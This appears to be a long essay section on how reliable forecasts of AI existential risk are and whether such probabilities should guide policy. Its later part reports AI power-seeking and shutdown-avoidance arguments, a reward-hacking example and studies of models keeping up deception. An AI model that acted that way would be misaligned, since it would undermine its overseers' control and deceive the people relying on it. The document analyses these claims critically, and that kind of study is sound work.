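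India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. In the 25-year forecasts, specialists had given these countries an average 72% chance of going nuclear, compared with 9% for countries that did not. The other forecasters had given 52% and 13%. Specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters.

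Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. Nine of the 40 changes happened, more than either group had expected, and both groups only narrowly beat the hindsight rule at 25 years. With each extra year, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what specialists can know. Building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has few comparable principles for predicting when a border will move. Someone in 1997 could have forecast nuclear proliferation fairly well by asking whether a country had an active weapons programme and believed its survival was at stake, and whether alliances or sanctions might stop it. One forecaster wrote that year that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten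 years away.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and only three countries acquired the bomb. The specialists' advantage remained when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired it too. Even so, Tetlock and colleagues concede that they made good results more likely by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They also projected from the trend in errors that, just after fifty years, border forecasts would become no better than answering 50% every time, while nuclear specialists would still beat that standard after a hundred. But the standard is very low for rare events, since always answering "no" to the 25-year nuclear questions would have given an error score of 0.12, half that of always answering 50%.

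### Economic averages

Economists have much longer records. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six statistical models on 136 annual data series, most beginning in the 1870s. The series covered ten variables, including growth, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. They fitted each model to 48 years of data, forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the exercise.

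Each forecast was a range that should contain the true average 68% of the time. For variables that tend to return to a stable level, such as growth in income per person, a simple model that expects each year's value to resemble the last did reasonably well. Half of its success rates lay between 61% and 80% at ten years and between 53% and 78% at 25. For variables that can move away from their past level and not return, such as interest rates, the best model used the latest value as its guess for the whole future. It worked well at ten years and passably at 25, but no model was reliable at 50.

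These results are encouraging for horizons of up to 25 years, but a long average is easier to forecast than a single event because good and bad years partly cancel out. The tests also overlap heavily, because the century after 1919 contains only four separate 25-year periods and two 50-year periods. The 136 series therefore provide less evidence than their number might suggest, including for the failure at 50 years.

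### What makes an outcome predictable decades ahead

Forecasters did best over 25 years when the outcome changed slowly, had happened before, and depended on causes they could observe. Tetlock and colleagues compare such forecasters to structural engineers, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can use the slope, the soil and the foundations to estimate how quickly the risk rises. A government could use an estimate of that kind, because a decision on a fifteen-year safety programme depends more on the chance of catastrophe by 2050 than on the exact year.

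Engineers have seen many houses slide, though, while AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from. The systems that might cause one also do not exist yet. Computing power and scores on standard tests are easier to forecast because forecasters can extend past trends. But these trends only indicate what AI will be able to do, and the harm also depends on the systems' goals and how people respond.

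*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that forecasting seems to work best when questions are clearly defined, and that clear definitions take a lot of work to produce for AI. One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions about a vague idea such as AGI and combine the answers, though even this fails for some concepts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that forecasters of existential risk learn very slowly whether they were right, and have few good short-term questions to practise on instead.

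The closest comparison to existential risk from AI in the 25-year study is nuclear war. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25. The other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average score of 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). For the whole century to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help anyone choose between the two forecasts.

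History happens only once, and Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the true yearly risk of nuclear war was 5% or a tiny fraction of that. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe will have the same problem. If 2050 arrives without one, a forecaster who gave it a 2% chance will have a Brier score of 0.0004, and one who gave it 0.1% will have a score of 0.000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the first forecaster thought the danger was twenty times greater.

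The study also suggests that people underestimate how risk accumulates over long periods. Most forecasters who gave at least a 10% chance for the first five years raised it for 10 and 25 years by less than a constant yearly risk implies. If people judge AI the same way, their figures for 2100 may be too low relative to their figures for 2030, provided the yearly risk doesn't fall.

### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

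The 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about extinction also included many short-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures, the experts had given the results that AI achieved an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Three were standard tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The experts had given that an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

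The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it still cost $7.50. So the tournament doesn't support a general rule that forecasters are too cautious about new inventions. The four AI results also don't count as four independent failures, since one unexpected improvement in language models could have produced them all.

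Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's full report, found that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, as averaging had done in the 25-year study, where it helped most at the longest horizon. This is some reason to prefer a panel's median forecast to that of any one member.

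The Forecasting Research Institute's most important finding for existential risk was that people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how high they estimated the risks by 2100. A government therefore can't settle the argument between worried and sceptical forecasters by siding with those who scored better. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

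The superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI researchers and superforecasters predicted lower AI scores on tests such as MATH than the systems achieved, and the superforecasters were the furthest off. The AI researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

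More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026.

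The largest error also came from mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given himself little credit for foresight there either, since he had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

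Todd says his own forecasts missed because progress sped up after 2024 and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters went wrong in the same way, much of the error comes from a single change of pace, and those who have since adjusted to it need not repeat the mistake.

People close to the field have sometimes forecast well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and on a test of machine learning research. They were 20 points too low on cybersecurity and slightly too high on one test of programming. Participants who expected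 human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so here too, short-run accuracy did not help show whose long-range forecast was better.

Forecasts about the economy have a mixed record. Epoch AI's group expected the leading companies to earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they earned $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's figures they had passed $100 billion by July. Yet most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, even though AI has come to do well on tests earlier than expected.

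Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. The 1964 forecast of high-IQ machines by 2000 was decades too early on any ordinary reading, whereas forecasters have underestimated progress over one to four years in the 2020s. It would be rash to assume that every forecast about AI in 2050 is wrong in the same direction, or to treat these errors as irrelevant.

### AI models as forecasters

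AI systems could now replace some of the human forecasters. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up on its standard set of questions. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means the scores are statistically indistinguishable. He works with a company that makes such systems, but a year earlier he had argued that they could not compete with the best human forecasters.

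*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from another contest. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out luck. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range and rich in data, which suits AI systems, and that the longer-range ones are still open. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the objection is sound. AI systems have no record of forecasting 25 years ahead because none of them existed 25 years ago.

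AI forecasters also seem to underestimate AI, as human forecasters do. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced a solution that September. Some experts he mentions doubt that these misses need a special explanation. But if AI forecasters underestimate AI for the same reasons people do, their agreement with human panels on dates or risks adds little evidence.

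Alexander describes a second weakness, which matters more for policy. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The systems have probably improved since, but the experts he spoke to thought they were still behind the top superforecasters. A government that asks whether a treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe is asking a conditional question, and it is harder than most because the answer depends on what the treaty would cause. For example, a country might sign only after a frightening accident, so treaties would be associated with greater danger even if they reduced it.

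### Technology and politics

In the 25-year study, specialists forecast a danger that depended on engineering better than one that depended mostly on politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar divide in AI. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. He correctly predicted chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and AI agents, and came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he also expected the internet to split into ideological camps and AI persuasion to shift people's political views, and neither happened as he described. In 2025 he and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario whose technical predictions have been roughly on track, but China has not centralised its AI laboratories as they expected.

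Kokotajlo's successes are remarkable for a forecast five years ahead, but Nardo chose him partly because he had done well. Nobody knows how many equally detailed forecasts from 2021 have been forgotten. Epoch AI's survey, whose participants were not chosen for past success, gives some evidence of the same divide. The median participant expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the true figure was about 0.6%.

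Nardo argues that politics will increasingly determine how AI turns out, for instance through whether the United States and China negotiate or how voters react to job losses. Anyone estimating existential risk has to judge these too. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment disagreed partly about how well society would respond. That question requires a political forecast decades ahead, so even an excellent record of predicting test scores would be weak evidence of which side was right.

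### Predicting twenty quiet years

The claim that AI danger will not become visible for two decades is a forecast, though people often treat it as the cautious default. It will be correct only if AI does not reach certain abilities before the late 2040s, or reaches them without producing evidence that persuades people who were not already worried.

The part of the forecast about AI's abilities resembles forecasts that have recently predicted progress too slow. The LEAP experts' median date for AGI is 2050, 24 years away, so if it comes only five years earlier than that, it will arrive within two decades. A policy that works only if AGI doesn't arrive in the next twenty years therefore relies on the kind of forecast that has done badly in the 2020s.

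The part about evidence is harder to judge because it depends on how people react. Epoch AI's participants expected the public to worry about AI sooner than it did, even though they underestimated some of AI's abilities. Powerful systems could therefore arrive earlier than forecast, while agreement about their danger comes later. A government would then have less time than it had planned for, and might not realize it.

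None of this shows that forecasters have underestimated the danger from AI. An AI that proves theorems decades earlier than researchers expected may still follow instructions, and the superforecasters who misjudged the Olympiad could be right that extinction is very unlikely. The closest to a direct test is a forecast about the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI's median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of that risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. But the rating describes how much a model could help an attacker, and more help does not always lead to more attacks.

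Many forecasters say that faster progress would still raise their estimates of the risk. The LEAP experts' figure for 2100 doubles if progress is rapid. Someone who trusts these experts' judgment about the danger but thinks they have underestimated the speed of progress has reason to move towards the higher figure. Going much beyond it would require an argument about how powerful AI will behave, because the forecasting record so far mainly concerns AI's capabilities.

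## Whether a probability with little evidence behind it should guide policy

Forecasters have a track record on AI's abilities and on ordinary political events, but not on catastrophes caused by AI. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore estimates of that risk, while others think even a rough number is better than a vague word. Whether an estimate should guide policy depends largely on how a government would use it.

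### The argument against using the numbers

The best-known case for ignoring such probabilities is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They object to governments using forecasts of extinction, but they don't mind researchers making them as an academic exercise, and they accept that people can put probabilities on one-off events.

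Their argument starts with the ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The forecaster could point to past frequencies, derive the number from a reliable model, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

Car insurers can estimate the chance of an accident from records of similar drivers, but nobody has such records for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried comparing it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons helps to judge whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

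Even plentiful records may not help much in estimating the chance of extinction. The blogger titotal gives an example in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks found that attacks become rarer in a regular pattern as the death toll rises. Extending that trend to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction within fifty years. But the data cover death tolls across only about three powers of ten, and the calculation extends the trend over another seven. If the trend curved down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times smaller.

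Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use a model to estimate from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Researchers have no comparable model for the risk from AI. Some have estimated how much computing power AGI needs by comparing it with the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control AGI.

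That leaves judgment, which varies enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Individual answers varied even more widely. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. The form of the question can matter even more. As titotal recounts, the organisers also surveyed college graduates, whose median answer was 2% when the question asked for a percentage. When the organisers instead gave examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Experts' answers may depend less on the form of the question than the public's do, but nobody can say which of the two answers the graduates really believed.

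Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining premise is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who impose a burden must be able to explain why, and they can't if the forecaster had no explanation to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download. Companies and users who would benefit from these models could fairly ask why they should give them up. If the only answer is a probability that nobody can justify or check, it should not guide policy.

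It is reasonable to demand an explanation, but AI is less of a special case than that demand suggests. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. The estimates came from the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million, and governments still had to decide whether to allow the research.

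### Rare events and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record is a poor substitute for explaining an estimate of a rare event, because scoring is very bad at catching people who overestimate such events. They imagine a forecaster, F, who knows and reports the true probability of every event. Another forecaster, G, also knows the true probabilities but never reports less than 1%, and so greatly overestimates one-in-a-million risks. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G departs from them on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. They calculate that F would need on the order of a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than G. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, F would need about a hundred million.

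Those totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck outweighs the tiny difference in their skill. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions and most of the luck cancels out. F would then need roughly 80,000 questions to have the same 95% chance of a better Brier score, or roughly 800 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. That is difficult but not hopeless, though it would be little help in judging forecasts of AI, because someone excellent at judging the risk of floods and plane crashes may have no idea whether a superintelligence would obey people.

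The logarithmic score is also lopsided, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that uncertain forecasters do best by reporting a number towards the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%. They get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 3.4%, although their middle guess is 0.1%. But this doesn't really distort the forecast for a government that wants to weigh costs against benefits, because the average is the forecaster's overall probability of catastrophe.

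People who know little about a risk can overestimate it by trying not to sound overconfident, a mistake titotal calls "humility bias". For example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption within fifty years, so he gives it a 5% chance. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. His ignorance is a reason to be unsure of his estimate, but it doesn't make an eruption more likely.

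### A ban and a research programme

How much these errors matter depends on the decision. Consider two measures, with invented figures. A ban on openly releasing the most capable AI models costs $10 trillion in lost benefits and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction this century. A programme of safety research costs $1 billion and removes a thousandth of the risk. If we value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. The ban is then worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above 1.25%, and the research if it is above 0.0125%.

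The AI experts' estimate of 3% would justify the ban, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. Either estimate easily justifies the research. Only someone who put the risk at something like 1 in 30 million would reject both policies.

These thresholds depend on the value placed on the future. If extinction counts as a thousand times worse because it also prevents future lives, the threshold for the ban falls to 0.00125%, which even the superforecasters' figure exceeds. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Infinite losses are useless for choosing policies because they would justify any measure that might slightly reduce any risk of extinction.

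But Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about finite losses. They point out that a 1% chance of killing billions of people would already support drastic policies. That has little to do with Pascal, since people ordinarily insure against a 1% chance of disaster, and they are right to if the chance really is 1%. The objection to the ban is still that nobody can show whether the risk is 1% or a hundredth of that.

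Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stating probabilities even when little evidence supports them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman notes that critics who call a risk "negligible" are also forecasting, but with a word that people interpret very differently. With numbers, people can find out exactly where they disagree and stake their reputations on their forecasts.

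Stating a probability as a number, instead of calling it "negligible", lets others check whether it is consistent with related estimates. One of Hickman's examples shows this through an unintended contradiction. A sceptic puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if that happened. But a 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it, is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total.

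People are not always clearer when they use numbers, though. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower. An accurate number may also leave out what matters. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but had not asked whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles.

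It is also much harder to hold forecasters accountable for predictions about extinction than for most predictions on Metaculus. On 11 February 2022, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine that year at 70%, and Russia invaded within two weeks. Forecasters can be held accountable for their shorter-range predictions about AI, but in the 2022 tournament their accuracy on such questions barely correlated with their estimates of the risk by 2100.

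So Hickman's reply only partly defends the ban. A government that publishes its estimate tells citizens that it believes the risk is above 1.25%, and they can ask what would change its mind. But they still have no good reason to share that belief, and Narayanan and Kapoor require one. The research is much easier to justify, because the government has to show only that the risk is not tiny.

Another reply is that doing nothing also rests on an estimate. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks people who argue that AI will be fine because nobody can predict how it will go. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* describes a similar habit among machine learning researchers, who seem to assume that all will go well until they see overwhelming evidence to the contrary. A reader commenting under Narayanan and Kapoor's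 essay pointed out that their belief that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is also a claim about a risk they say nobody can estimate.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the ban is right. A government that refuses the ban may think the risk is below 1.25%, or that the ban would remove much less than a tenth of it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. This is a sensible rule for ordinary legislation, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. People who would die in a catastrophe could also reasonably reject a policy of letting companies risk one. The research programme needs little justification of this kind because it forbids nothing, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would help even if the risk were negligible.

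The claim that a ban removes a tenth of the risk also requires an estimate of the risk without the ban. Another reader of the essay pointed out that astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody acts. That assumption does not work for AI, which would not exist if nobody acted, and companies that build AI already try to make it controllable because customers want that. It is therefore unclear what the risk would be without the policy, so nobody can calculate how much the policy reduces it.

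### Whether theory can stand in for data

A good enough argument might make up for a lack of records. The most developed argument for expecting AI to take control is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek it. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the claim's defenders have not established a version strong enough to imply a catastrophe.

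Even if power would help many agents achieve their goals, it does not follow that they would seek it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For an existential catastrophe to occur, AI systems would have to want so much power, and care so little about people, that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

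Some researchers expect this because training often gives AI the wrong goals. In one experiment, a program earned rewards for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that faults like this will continue, but he finds no example nearly serious enough to support that expectation, and many of the examples come from very simple systems. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

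That is weak evidence, because a model can describe good conduct without following it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites one study in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and another in which they advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. But neither result shows a model trying to disempower humanity, so they don't prove the strong claim either.

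Thorstad also examines a theorem that the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simple example, an AI can either shut down or enter a room where it can choose between two outcomes. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two outcomes, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, the AI does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for most ways of assigning rewards, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer. They conjecture that AI systems would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

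Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is very different from disempowering humanity. In the theorem, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek that too. The count is also easy to reverse. Designers could replace shutdown with a "Dreamland" of many harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the AI could never leave. If Dreamland had four such states and the room had two, most ways of assigning rewards would favour Dreamland. A clever AI might see that Dreamland was much the same as being off, but in that case nobody could predict its behaviour by counting states, either here or in the original argument.

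His most important objection is that counting possible goals is a poor way to predict which goals training will produce. A person who would help an old lady across the road could in principle have preferred to rob her, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Neither fact makes an ordinary person likely to become a robber, because upbringing doesn't pick values at random.

These objections leave the case for danger incomplete, but they don't show that AI is safe. Thorstad also tests the strong claim that a wide range of AI systems would probably pursue catastrophic amounts of power. A government worried about a 1% risk could rely on a much weaker claim, since one sufficiently powerful system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. But the government can't determine from theory alone whether the chance is 1% or 0.001%.

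Long arguments are hard to turn into numbers. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI has six premises, and one can estimate the overall risk by giving each a probability and multiplying them. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver used this method to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed a 50% chance of surviving each stage and arrived at 2%. titotal thinks Silver probably overlooked that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. The same mistake would make the risk from AI look too low, while giving each premise too high a probability would make it look too high.

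The asteroid model is more trustworthy because observations support its main parts. Researchers could give the theory of power-seeking similar support by measuring what it leaves open, such as whether more capable models become more willing to sacrifice people's interests for their own goals. Until some of those measurements exist, the unfinished theory is a good reason to fund the research programme but a poor reason to impose the ban.

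### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting the evidence separately, using Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics.

He illustrates it with a six-sided die that has only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one side in six definitely has a star, so belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome. Two sides are definitely blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who wants a single probability might answer 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

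Lohn writes the evidence as [*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* is certainty that the event will happen, *N* is certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. The three add up to one. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calculates belief as *C*, plausibility as *C* + *I*, and probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves out ignorance.

Two experts who both give a 25% chance of catastrophe could therefore differ greatly in how much they know. Suppose we write each expert's evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance as three numbers. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] has no ignorance, so belief, plausibility and probability are all 25%. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing. The probability is still 25%, because there is three times as much evidence against catastrophe as for it, but belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%.

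The difference affects how useful the research programme would be. If the expert means [0.25, 0.75, 0], the evidence is complete and more study would hardly change the number, so the government faces a gamble with known odds. If the expert means [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], new evidence could move the estimate a long way in either direction, and research might show whether the ban is necessary. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe.

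The answers could also show what people disagree about. In Rosenberg and colleagues' 2023 experiment, the worried group's starting estimate was 250 times the sceptics'. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics' evidence might have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they didn't know. The reasons they gave suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for it, but nobody asked them in a way that would settle this.

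Supporters of the ban can point to a plausibility of 99.7% and opponents to a belief of 0.1%, and the mathematics does not determine which figure a government should follow. Lohn expects that very high plausibility figures may push governments towards stronger action. Governments should be wary of that, because plausibility is high whenever people have found little evidence against something, as is the case for many dangers that nobody has studied.

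Even the 25% depends on how one treats ignorance. Using Lohn's formula amounts to assuming that the unseen sides of the die resemble the visible ones. If each unseen side is instead assumed to have a 50% chance of having a star, the probability rises from 1/3 to about 42%. Under the same assumption, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives a probability of about 50%, while [0.25, 0.75, 0] still gives 25%.

Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose two experts put catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they mean only that they have this much evidence for catastrophe and are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief in it is 32%. If they mean that the remaining 85% and 80% is evidence against it, one standard rule gives 4.2%, and another, which treats their disagreement as ignorance, gives 3%. These rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but most AI experts have read much the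 same research. Lohn offers a different method for shared evidence and admits that it is an important shortcoming that the various rules give such different results.

### Which uses need a precise number

Of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) had already concluded that no estimate of human extinction rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. Beard and colleagues explain that opinion has such influence because sparse evidence leaves the final answer close to the starting estimate, whereas in most sciences evidence gradually corrects a poor one.

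Beard and colleagues rated ten methods and found none that was best at everything. Surveys that average people's opinions scored medium for rigour and low for handling uncertainty. Methods that help experts improve their answers scored higher on both. One example is the Delphi technique, the kind of repeated, anonymous questioning that Saeri and colleagues later used for AI. It can't supply evidence that none of the experts has, however. Beard and colleagues also recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses one set of words for how likely something is and another for how confident its authors are. That gives officials some of what Lohn wants without new mathematics.

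How accurate a probability has to be depends on its use. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), the working paper that preceded the review, distinguishes between predicting a catastrophe, setting priorities and coordinating people who disagree. Prediction needs an accurate probability because insurers and governments use it to compare costs with benefits. The case for the ban depends on a prediction of this kind. Its supporters need to know only whether the risk is above or below 1.25%, but current estimates for AI aren't good enough to show that.

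Policymakers may need only a ranking of risks to set priorities. Rowe and Beard quote an estimate of one in ten million a year for an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction, or about 0.0007% by 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is around 500 times higher, so AI would still rank first even if they had overestimated it a hundredfold. It would rank below asteroids if the college graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million were right. Policymakers also can't divide a budget by likelihood alone, since some dangers cost less to reduce than others. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum, 2020), a reply to the review, adds that analysts must account for how severe each catastrophe would be.

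Rowe and Beard think an agreed upper or lower bound may be enough for coordination. If officials who disagree about everything else accept that the risk from AI is at least 0.0125%, they can start the research programme while they continue to argue about the ban.

Rowe and Beard warn that a probability estimate produced to raise awareness or justify further study may be quite unsuitable for allocating money. Many public estimates of AI risk are of this kind. In an interview that Harford quotes, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". His remark is a fair reason to investigate the danger, but the 10% figure should not be used in a calculation about a $10 trillion ban.

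A very wide range of possible probabilities is no reason to ignore a risk. Rowe and Beard cite a study that put the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%. A yearly risk that could be as high as 7% deserves more attention than one that is certainly low. This argument is weaker for AI, because the nuclear range came from a model of how such a war could start, while the highest figures for AI are personal opinions. For example, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50%, but calls that estimate poorly thought out and weakly endorsed.

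## What the absence of warning signs shows

Officials who distrust estimates of AI risk can look at what has happened instead. If AI spreads through the economy for twenty years without an event that persuades the doubters, many people will conclude that the danger was imaginary. How strongly those twenty years support that conclusion depends on whether dangerous AI would have produced warning signs by then.

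### What twenty quiet years are worth

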